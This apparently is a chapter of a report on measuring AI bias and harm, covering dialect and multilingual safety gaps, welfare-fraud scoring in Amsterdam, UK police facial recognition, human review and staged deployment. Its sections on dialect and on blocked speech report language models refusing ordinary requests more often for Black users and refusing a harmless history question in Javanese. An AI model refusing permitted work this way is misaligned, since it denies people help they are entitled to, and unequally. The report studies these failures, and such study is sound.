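*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on three models from 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. The models rated the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When they rated each tweet separately, all three rated the standard version as more articulate, by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, but differences in determination were negligible. When they rated both tweets together, the gaps usually grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. Side-by-side comparison is closer to what a model does when an employer asks for a shortlist, so testing one text at a time may underestimate the bias.

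Kondapally and colleagues also found that labelling the dialect often made the bias worse, which they say contradicts the 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues. The two results may be compatible, because the 2024 study named African Americans, whereas the newer one named the dialect. Developers may have trained models to speak well of African Americans but not of their dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) fits this explanation. In tests on seven dialects, including Bavarian, describing someone as a dialect speaker increased the bias more than using the dialect did.

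Dialect can also change how a model interprets a text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models from 2024 and 2025 on 17,479 tweets and their translations. Each model gave the two versions different sentiment labels (positive, negative or neutral) in 15% to 53% of pairs. Poor translation could cause some of these differences, so the researchers translated the translations back and rechecked the pairs where the model gave the original tweet and the back-translation the same label. For Gemma 3, agreement between the labels for the original tweets and their translations rose only from 84.9% to 86.6%, which suggests that poor translation explains little of its disagreement.

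All six models also tended to continue text in standard English, even after a passage in African American English. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman and Demeester, 2026) found the same tendency with real conversations, most strongly in a version of Gemini that reasons before it answers. But a model that uses more dialect isn't necessarily better. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-4, when asked to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English, produced a caricature that borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin. A better test is whether users get the variety they ask for and whether the quality of the help stays the same.

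Safety training can also lead models to treat users unequally. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two open models from 2025 ordinary writing tasks on topics such as religion and politics. The models refused more often when users said they were Black. They answered users who wrote in dialect, but more negatively than they answered users of standard English.

These studies mostly used open or older models, which are easier to examine than the strongest commercial ones. They are good evidence that the bias persisted in models released after 2024, but they can't show how large it is in the systems companies released in late 2026.

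### Advice in less-resourced languages

Hausa, Javanese and Igbo have many speakers but little digital text for developers to train on. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on such languages. In a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about 1% of harmful requests in English, compared with 28% in Kamba, 32% in Hausa, 34% in Javanese and 38% in Igbo. It almost always followed ordinary instructions in English, but did so only about 80% of the time in less-resourced languages.

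Part of the cause is the reward models that developers use to score answers in training. Lucas and colleagues report that in less-resourced languages these models pick the better answer 49% to 50% of the time, no better than chance. More training with such scores can't teach a model much about safe behaviour in those languages.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that language models produced harmful content about three times as often in less-resourced languages as in well-resourced ones, even when users had no ill intent.

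The gap seems to have narrowed since then but not closed. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 75 prompts in six languages. None of the English answers was unsafe, but 35 of the 375 answers (9.3%) in the other five languages were, with rates from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. The model is small, the study used the same 75 prompts in every language, and it relied on one model for translation and another for grading.

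Machine grading is a serious weakness in these tests because a grader's error rates can differ between languages. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe in both English and Igbo, and the grader catches 80% of those in each language. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in English and 10% in Igbo, it will report unsafe rates of 2.6% and 11.4%, even though the true rates are equal. A grader that misses more unsafe answers in Igbo could instead hide a real gap. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared labels for the same answers in the original language and in two machine translations. All three labels agreed for only 60% to 86% of answers in Igbo and Swahili. Testers need fluent speakers to check at least a sample of answers in each language before they trust a difference between languages.

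Health advice is easier to grade because medical guidelines supply correct answers. *HerHealthEval* (2026) tested a model on 540 matched questions about women's health in each of three languages. This is the share of patients who needed a doctor but whom the model classed as routine:

| Version of the model | English | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.8% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| After extra training in all three languages | 71.1% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
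| After further training to correct the risk ratings | 59.0% | 57.2% | 55.8% |

After the extra training, the model improved slightly in English but almost entirely stopped sending French- and Arabic-speaking patients to a doctor. A developer who checked only English would have missed this. The model's consistency score in French rose from 54% to 98% because it nearly always gave the same wrong answer. The corrected version treats the three languages about equally but still misses more than half the patients who need a doctor, so it would fail any reasonable minimum standard.

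*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), on medical advice in Hausa, argues that most multilingual tests measure the wrong thing because they count refusals, when confident mistakes put patients at greater risk. It proposes counting clinically wrong answers that contain no hedge. This is a better measure than AILuminate's check for disclaimers, but testers should also count hedged mistakes, since a patient with no doctor nearby may still act on them.

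Models can be less safe in English than in another language. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), six medical models passed 14% to 36% of safety conversations in Japanese and 8% to 16% in English. The researchers attribute the failures to the models' specialised medical training rather than to either language. Japanese has far more digital text than Hausa, so the result doesn't contradict the findings on less-resourced languages.

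### Missed harm and blocked speech

Platforms also use language models to moderate what people post. Newer moderation models cover many more languages than older ones (17 for PolyGuard and 119 for Qwen3Guard), but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that much of their training data is machine-translated English. A translated list of English insults won't include a caste slur that has no English equivalent. In a test across 28 languages, models acting as graders struggled to recognise subtle harms such as microaggressions.

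A filter can also block harmless requests. Lucas and colleagues describe how GPT-4 refused to answer a Javanese-speaking student's question about the mass killings of 1965–66 in Indonesia, but answered the same question in English. Testers should therefore report how often a model gives harmful answers and how often it refuses harmless requests in each language, because a developer can easily lower either rate by letting the other rise.

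A correction made to a model in English may not take effect in other languages. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) summarises experiments in which researchers edited facts inside a model in English, and the edits often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. A developer who edits a model in English to stop it repeating a withdrawn medical rule would need to check its answer again in Tamil.

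Buyers probably won't find such results in many system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Reuel and colleagues gave developers' reports up to 2025 low scores for covering differences between groups. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training rarely happens outside English and that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

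A useful system card would list the languages tested, the number of prompts in each, both error rates, who wrote the prompts, and who checked the grading. An overall "multilingual" score has the same defect as a pooled selection rate, because good results in French and Spanish can hide poor results in Hausa.

### The case against imported tests

Liz Orembo, a researcher at Research ICT Africa, argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) that adding languages would solve only part of the problem. Orembo distinguishes model risks, such as help with biological weapons, from deployment risks, which arise between a system, the institution using it and the people it affects. A model can pass every test for model risks and still do harm inside a welfare system that allows no appeals. Orembo adds that safety rules written elsewhere tend to assume working courts, data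 protection authorities with real powers and a press that exposes failures. Publishing a risk report may change nothing where these are missing.

She also points to a failure that a test could catch. A United Nations scientific panel reported that machine translation had rendered antibiotics as insecticides. Tests rarely catch such errors because few include the affected languages. Of the 207 safety studies that Lucas and colleagues reviewed, 18 meaningfully evaluated less-resourced languages.

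Local judgement matters even where translation is good. Banerjee and colleagues describe a test covering 11 cultures, in which small and medium-sized models looked safe on standard toxicity measures but gave answers that local reviewers considered insensitive or harmful. Training the models on those reviewers' preferences substantially reduced the harmful answers and often improved answers to ordinary questions. This is evidence that cultural harm is specific enough for developers to reduce it.

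The Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists to write 2,000 Hindi prompts for AILuminate, half on hate and half on sex-related crimes. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* describes a larger project, led by Microsoft and Google DeepMind staff, that is developing more than 7,000 prompts combining text and images in languages including Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. Native speakers check the prompts, and the team is adapting the 12 hazards to each region instead of just translating them.

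Government institutes have tried joint testing. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from Singapore AISI and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, covers ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. It reports that graders lacked detailed common standards, that the results came from a single run in each language, and that some languages had few reviewers.

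Testing remains weakest for African languages. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes a study of which languages are ready for a benchmark, done with Masakhane, an African network of language researchers. Too few models and automatic graders can handle African languages, so the people whose languages models handle worst will wait longest for a test.

The time needed for testing explains some of the delay. If a fluent speaker needs two minutes to check a prompt, checking AILuminate's 12,000 official prompts would take 400 hours in each language, not counting the time to read the answers. For 7,000 languages, that comes to 2.8 million hours. A smaller test can still be useful. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 300 well-chosen prompts, that suggests a failure rate below about 1% on prompts of that kind. Developers could start with languages that many people already use for medical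 or legal questions, and state which languages nobody has tested.

Local tests make results harder to compare across languages, because a caste slur in Hindi and an ethnic slur in Hausa aren't the same test item. Adding local prompts to a shared core would keep results somewhat comparable. Somebody also has to decide who speaks for a community. Lucas and colleagues count at least 22 countries that require automated content moderation, and warn that governments can use it for censorship. If a ministry alone defines local harm, it may include criticism of itself.

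Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, with civil society groups closely involved, since few of Africa's 54 countries could staff one alone. The institute could write local prompts and test imported models independently. It would need access to those models, which safety institutes elsewhere get mostly through voluntary agreements with developers.

### Disclosure where no single target fits

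Even a perfect set of prompts wouldn't settle what counts as fair for a model with thousands of uses. A rule on selection rates makes sense for hiring but not for translating a poem. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes duties to gather and publish information, without requiring a particular result.

Raman and colleagues propose that providers study how their development choices, such as fine-tuning data, affect fairness later. Providers would also disclose whom they supply with models, or at least release enough information for outsiders to do this research. Deployers, who are closer to users, would disclose information about them and about how the system personalises its answers. They would also evaluate the model's outputs, the decisions people make with those outputs and the wider effects on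 society. Raman and colleagues want the rules to spare smaller companies undue burdens.

They divide the work this way because nobody can yet reliably predict how a change in training data will affect a particular use. It would be almost impossible to check whether providers had met a legal duty to make their models "fair", but easy to check whether they had published results by language. Publishing poor results may also embarrass a company into improving them.

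A company could publish a terrible result for Hausa and still keep selling its model. Raman and colleagues accept that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability, and that it can do harm if it exposes sensitive information. Their argument against fixed targets applies mainly to providers. When a clinic uses a general-purpose model to sort its calls, the task and the patients are known and each call has a right answer, so the clinic can set a pass mark for each group, as it would for any other product. The clinic still depends on the provider for facts it can't discover itself, such as which languages the safety training covered and whether the model has changed since the last test.

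## Following the system into use

A test result describes a system under conditions the testers arranged. Once an organisation starts using the system, other people decide who is exposed to it, where to set its threshold, how to act on its outputs and who can appeal. Any of these decisions can raise a group's risk even if the software stays the same. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that the biggest weakness of benchmarks may be that they can't capture how people interpret and act on a system's outputs. The paper therefore recommends field testing.

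### False alerts in a crowd

Suppose police set up a camera in a shopping street, and software compares each passing face with a watchlist. It scans 100,000 people who aren't on the list. Of these, 80,000 belong to group A, which has a false-alert rate of 0.1%, and 20,000 belong to group B, which has a rate of 0.5%. Group A gets 80 false alerts and group B gets 100. Group B makes up 20% of the people scanned but receives 56% of the false alerts.

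If the police move the camera to a street where half the people belong to group B, the same software produces 50 false alerts for group A and 250 for group B.

The number of false alerts also depends on the threshold, the similarity score a comparison must reach before the software alerts officers. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people. Suppose the police raise it, and the false-alert rates fall to 0.04% for group A and 0.2% for group B. The original crowd now produces 32 + 40 = 72 false alerts. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) refers to a national requirement of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces scanned. The system now meets that limit on average, although group B's rate is twice the limit.

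Officers also need to know how often an alert is right. Suppose that, at the original threshold, the software correctly spots 36 wanted people from group A and 9 from group B. An alert is right 31% of the time for group A (36 of 116 alerts) and 8% of the time for group B (9 of 109). An officer who assumes that a flagged person is probably the wanted one will usually be wrong, especially about group B.

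### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare system more carefully than most cities do, and still got different results in live use. Caseworkers read each benefit application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would choose which applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

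Amsterdam had reason to be careful because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after authorities using an algorithm wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city consulted outside experts, tested for bias and chose a type of model whose reasoning staff could inspect. The model, trained on 3,400 past investigations, used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age.

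Developers then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the results. It is based on the model's code and on tests that the city ran for the journalists. The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. This was 17.7% for people without Dutch nationality and 13.7% for Dutch people. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

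The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before replacing a process. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. They did the reverse for cases that had not deserved it. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data. On the test data, Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in a public register, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive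 characteristics.

The correction dealt only with nationality. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model might still be unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. Lighthouse Reports later checked for bias against full-time parents, which the city had not done. It found that among applicants who had done nothing wrong, these parents were more likely than others to be flagged even before reweighting, and that reweighting widened the gap.

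In 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than intended and was about as good as caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others.

The threshold explains part of this failure. More than half the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the model's scores were probably too high for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports argues that a higher threshold would have fixed the excess of flags, but that the threshold can't easily explain the reversed bias. Chance might explain some of it. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, the women's rate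 would be 22% higher, but the difference would fall just short of statistical significance (*z* = 1.8).

Accounts of the pilot also conflict on whether a person reviewed the same applications as the model. The Pulitzer Center's article, first published by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that one did. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, which left the city unable to compare the two. The register describes staff checking the applications that the model had flagged, but those checks don't show which applications a caseworker would have chosen independently.

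The Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and advocates, opposed the pilot most strongly. Its comments led the city to drop age and several other variables, but the council stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system.

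De Koning's reply doesn't answer the council's argument about proportionality. Making errors equal across groups changes who is wrongly investigated, but it doesn't justify screening every applicant. A better reply is that the city was looking for incorrect applications, which are more common than fraudulent ones, and that caseworkers were already screening everyone.

The project's staff wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but they could not rule out that it was discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found an algorithm with "enormous bias" very hard to justify. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

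Stopping was reasonable, because the model had shown no clear benefit to justify the risk. But the city went back to caseworkers its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch people, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

### Police face recognition in the laboratory

British police use face recognition in several ways. Retrospective searches compare a picture from an investigation, such as a CCTV image, with photographs taken of people in custody. Live systems scan crowds for people on a watchlist. Officers can also photograph someone with a phone and run a search.

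In the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a national measurement institute tested the software behind retrospective searches of the Police National Database. It photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 images. The false positive rates below are the share of searches that returned somebody when the right person wasn't there:

| Threshold | Right person found | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
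|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate for Black people overall was 5.5%, but it differed greatly between women and men. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software still found Asian people more often (98%) than White people (91%) or Black people (87%). In an earlier test of different software, NeoFace, the laboratory also found that false positives depended on the threshold. According to ID Tech Wire, there were none at 0.64, but at 0.58 and below there were significantly more for Black people than for Asian or White people.

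In a retrospective search, a false match harms the person in the custody photograph, who may become a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the submitted picture, so the police's choice of pictures also affects which groups are harmed. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches when each group had an equal share of the submitted pictures, but 9% when the shares resembled those among people arrested. The laboratory concluded that the choice of pictures can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

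These rates don't show how often searches go wrong in real investigations. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear. The real database contains about 19 million images, over 100 times as many as the test database, so a search has many more chances of finding a lookalike. The laboratory also left out the officers who check the results.

### What happened when the police used it

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced potential matches also fell, from 56% to 14%. The council reversed its decision a month after making it because forces complained of fewer leads.

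That fall doesn't show how many correct matches the police lost. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7 correct matches in 100, so many of the matches that disappeared in practice may have been false. But blurred street images may score lower than the volunteers' photographs, in which case many correct matches disappeared too. The police could find out by investigating a sample of matches that score between the two thresholds.

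Officials have refused to disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that the software found the right person in more than 99% of test searches at the setting police use. Given the laboratory's results, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women was at least 9.9%. Police forces run around 25,000 searches a month.

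The government published the test results in December 2025. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard about the bias only the week before, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called the delay disappointing. The Home Office had bought a replacement that was due to go into use in 2026, but in November 2026 its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) gave the date as 2027. The same announcement promised a law requiring independent bias tests and a watchdog that could seek court orders against forces that break the rules.

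Live systems have raised a different concern, which is that they correctly identify some groups more often than others. Essex Police paused its cameras after Cambridge University researchers tested them in the field. Computer Weekly reported that the study found the system significantly more likely to correctly identify Black participants than others, and more likely to identify men than women. Neither this study nor a second one by the National Physical Laboratory found that the system falsely identified too many people.

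A gap in correct matches can still be unfair. Wanted people from one group are more likely to be caught, and missing people at risk of harm, who are also on the watchlist, are less likely to be found if they belong to other groups. The second study found no significant differences at thresholds of 55, 60 and 65 (on a different scale from the retrospective software's). In May 2026 Essex said it was confident that a threshold of 55 was fair. Its own review of past deployments found no disparity in alerts, stops or arrests. But it doesn't routinely record the demographics of its watchlists, which makes it harder to tell whether a future disparity comes from the software or the list.

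Officers affect exposure even more directly when they choose whom to scan. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian, describes officer-initiated scans of 271 people in 2025. Ethnic minority people made up 24% of those scanned, compared with about 7% of the local population and 11% of arrests. Even if the software had the same error rate for everyone, a minority resident would be about four times as likely as a white one to experience an error.

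A stop can be harmful even if it doesn't lead to an arrest. In 2024, live facial recognition cameras in London misidentified Shaun Thompson, a community worker, as his brother, who was on a watchlist. He says officers held him for 30 minutes, and CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* reports that they threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints. He and the campaigner Silkie Carlo challenged the force's policy and lost in April 2026. The judges said the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. The ruling decided whether the policy was lawful but didn't measure error rates for different groups.

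### Can human review catch the errors?

The Home Office's main answer to the bias is that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every potential match, and that nobody acts on the software's result alone. This review can prevent many wrongful investigations, but it doesn't necessarily make the remaining errors fairer. If officers reject 80% of each group's false alerts in the shopping street example, 16 of the 180 remain for group A and 20 for group B, so group B still gets 56%. If they reject 80% of group A's but only 60% of group B's, perhaps because people tend to be worse at telling apart faces from other ethnic groups, 40 remain for group B and its share rises to 71%.

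Experiments give reason to doubt that reviewers judge independently. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked volunteers to rate how alike two faces were. Some first saw an earlier decision on whether the faces matched, and their ratings shifted towards it whether they believed it came from a person or a computer. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen had people predict the behaviour of criminal defendants with the help of a risk score. The participants did worse than the algorithm alone, and the scores led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants.

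Other results are more encouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no sign that people trusted an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. In one experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, but Dutch civil servants did not show this pattern shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. Reviewers may therefore be more careful when they know that a system can discriminate, but scandals are not a reliable way to teach them this.

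Experience outside the laboratory supports caution. Doctors corrected little of the bias in the care-management software described earlier. British police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that facial recognition matches were intelligence rather than evidence, and that some made too few further enquiries. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays The Guardian's account, adds that officers relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases. The inspectors' findings came almost a year after the Home Office had said that forces were reissuing their guidance.

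An organisation that relies on human review should therefore test the reviewers too. It can mix known false matches into their work and record how many they catch for each group. It can also ask them to judge each case before they see the software's result. Reviewing flagged cases can't find people the system wrongly failed to flag, so someone also needs to check a random sample of the unflagged cases.

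### Releasing a system in stages

A staged release lets an organisation find these problems before they affect many people. It starts with silent running, in which the system processes real cases while staff continue to decide every case without seeing its outputs. Investigators then check the cases that the system flagged, the cases that staff flagged, and a random sample of cases that neither flagged, to see how the system and the staff treat each group.

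Silent running must include enough cases from small groups. To show that a group's false-alert rate is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 scans of people in that group without a false alert. A silent camera still captures people's faces, so the police need a lawful basis for the trial. Reinvestigating a benefit claim can also worry the claimant, even if the result has no consequences.

If the system passes, the organisation can run a limited pilot, for example in one office, with a maximum number of cases and a quick way to reverse wrong decisions. A randomly chosen part of the caseload should stay with the old process so that the organisation can compare the two.

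The stopping rules should be in writing before the pilot starts. Suppose a benefits office will accept a system that wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, and the pilot includes 200 correct claims from group B. At that rate, the office would expect 10 wrongful flags. If it stops the pilot at 17 wrongful flags, it has about a 2% chance of stopping a system whose true rate is 5%, and about an 80% chance of stopping one whose true rate is 10%. Other rules can require an immediate stop after a single serious event, such as a wrongful arrest. Somebody outside the project should have the power to enforce the rules, because the people who built a system will often want more time.

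After full release, the organisation should keep these records for each group:

| Record | Possible warning | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned or assessed, with place and threshold | One group's exposure rises | A change of location may explain it |
| Errors found in random checks | One group's error rate rises | Small groups' rates fluctuate by chance |
| Staff overrides | Staff almost never overrule the system | The system may be accurate, or staff may not be checking |
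| Appeals and their results | One group wins more of its appeals | Only people with strong cases may appeal |

A new software version or a new threshold should send the system back to silent running, since the earlier results may no longer apply.

### Complaints and incident reports

Complaints are a poor substitute for random checks. Suppose the police stop all 180 people who trigger false alerts, 80 from group A and 100 from group B. If 20% of those in group A complain but only 5% of those in group B, the police receive 16 complaints from group A and 5 from group B. Judging by complaints, group A appears to have the bigger problem, although group B had more false stops.

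People may not complain because they don't speak the language well, fear the police, depend on the office that treated them badly, or don't know that software was involved. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch says that police don't log their use of retrospective searches, so people could become suspects without realising why. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the Police National Database, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a false match.

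Police could give everyone they stop a card saying that software prompted the stop and explaining how to challenge it. They could also ask an independent body to interview a random sample of those people, whether or not they complained. Benefits offices can do the same with applicants they investigated and cleared.

An incident report should record the software version, the threshold, the input, what staff did, the harm and, if the person affected agrees to disclose it, the group they belong to. It should also prompt a search for similar cases, because one person's complaint may be the only visible sign of a fault that affects hundreds. Reports need to reach regulators quickly, which did not happen with the bias in the police database.

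Public logs help organisations learn from each other's failures, but they rely heavily on news coverage and can't give error rates. They can also omit important details. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Essex Police Suspends Live Facial Recognition Over Racial Bias* (2026) says that the system "disproportionately identified Black individuals". A reader could easily take that to mean false alerts, but the Cambridge study found a difference in correct alerts.

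## Measuring harm to a whole community

An organisation can record every error its system makes, broken down by group, and still miss harm to a community. Some harm comes from the combined effect of many decisions, and some damages things that people share, such as a language.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) distinguishes three kinds of harm, using the example of facial recognition that is biased against people of colour. Individual harm is the harm to a person who suffers discrimination because of the system. Collective harm is the sum of these harms across a group, whose members may not know each other. Societal harm is damage to an interest that everyone shares. In this case, everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats people equally.

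An auditor can estimate collective harm by adding up errors. If police wrongly stop 300 people for 20 minutes each, the group loses 100 hours. To look for further harm, the auditor can ask what would remain if the police fully compensated those 300 people. Other residents might still avoid the street or stop reporting crimes. These may also be harms to individuals, just to more of them, but a count of wrongful stops would still leave them out.

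Smuha also explains why complaints rarely reveal societal harm. Even people who know that a system affected them may lose too little to justify challenging it, or may consent to a practice that benefits them but harms others. Societal harm tends to appear late and to build up through repeated use, so a test before release is unlikely to detect it.

Community-level harm can be societal harm on the scale of a neighbourhood or a language community. It can also consist entirely of harm to individuals that people notice only when they compare many decisions, for example when the same people lose out everywhere.

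### Rejection by every employer

A job applicant can usually recover from one rejection by applying elsewhere. This is harder if many employers screen applicants with the same or similar software, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture.

Testers compare how often people are rejected by every employer they apply to with how often this would happen if employers' decisions were independent. If each employer rejects 42% of applicants and decisions are independent, about 3% of people who apply to four employers (0.42⁴) will be rejected by all of them. Real positions have different rejection rates, so testers multiply the rates for the positions each person applied for, then average the results across applicants. Someone who applies for four positions that each reject 70% of applicants has a 24% chance of being rejected for all of them, even if the decisions are independent.

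Bommasani and colleagues made this comparison for pymetrics, the screening company where pooling the results had hidden racial gaps. Its models rejected 42% of applications on average. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected for all of them. Among those who applied for ten, 4% were rejected for all of them, although only 522 people sent that many applications. At every number of applications, the share of people rejected for every position was higher than it would have been if the decisions were independent.

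Some of this was automatic, because 42 models were each used by more than one company and gave an applicant the same score every time. But few applicants were scored by the same model twice. More often, different models scored the same game results, which pymetrics reused for up to 330 days, and probably weighted them in similar ways.

The researchers found no such excess in an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms:

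| Applications per person | Rejected everywhere, if decisions were independent | Rejected everywhere, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The comparison allows for the two datasets' different success rates, but not for their other differences. The experiment covered entry-level jobs in the United States and counted callbacks from employers. About a quarter of applications received one. The pymetrics data covers jobs up to director level in many countries and counts recommendations by software. Some of the 108 firms in the experiment probably used screening software too, but from different vendors.

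The most important difference may be that Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants vary. Suppose half of all applicants have a 20% chance of rejection at each employer and the other half have a 64% chance. The average rejection rate is still 42%, and each employer decides independently, but all four employers reject 8.5% of applicants. Much of the excess at pymetrics could therefore reflect real differences between applicants. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality and that this affects the finding.

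The excess is good evidence that the same people kept failing, but weaker evidence that shared software caused it. A better test would follow real applicants and compare their results at employers that share a vendor with their results at employers that don't. The cause matters because a vendor's mistake about a person can recur at every employer that uses that vendor, which is more likely to shut the person out completely than unrelated mistakes by several vendors.

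The researchers used simulations to test whether people could avoid being rejected everywhere by applying more widely. In the simulation described earlier, which scored past applicants on 495 models, each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But nobody applies for that many jobs, so a more realistic version limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with a model the person had actually faced, about 145 models on average. People then needed 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. Even a recommendation only gets an application to a human recruiter.

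### How patrols shape crime records

Decisions can also affect each other over time, when a system's output changes the data it later learns from. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, and those patrols produce new records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this process as repeated draws from an urn:

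1. The urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B.
2. Each day the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and send an officer to the area that matches its colour.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of that colour.
4. The next day they draw from the updated urn.

The area without an officer adds no balls, however much crime it has.

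Suppose the two areas have equal crime, but the urn starts with 60 records from A and 40 from B because police used to patrol A more. If each patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime, the next 100 patrols will find about 6 crimes in A and 4 in B. The totals become about 66 and 44, so A still has 60% of the records. Chance can shift that share, but nothing in the process moves it towards the correct 50%.

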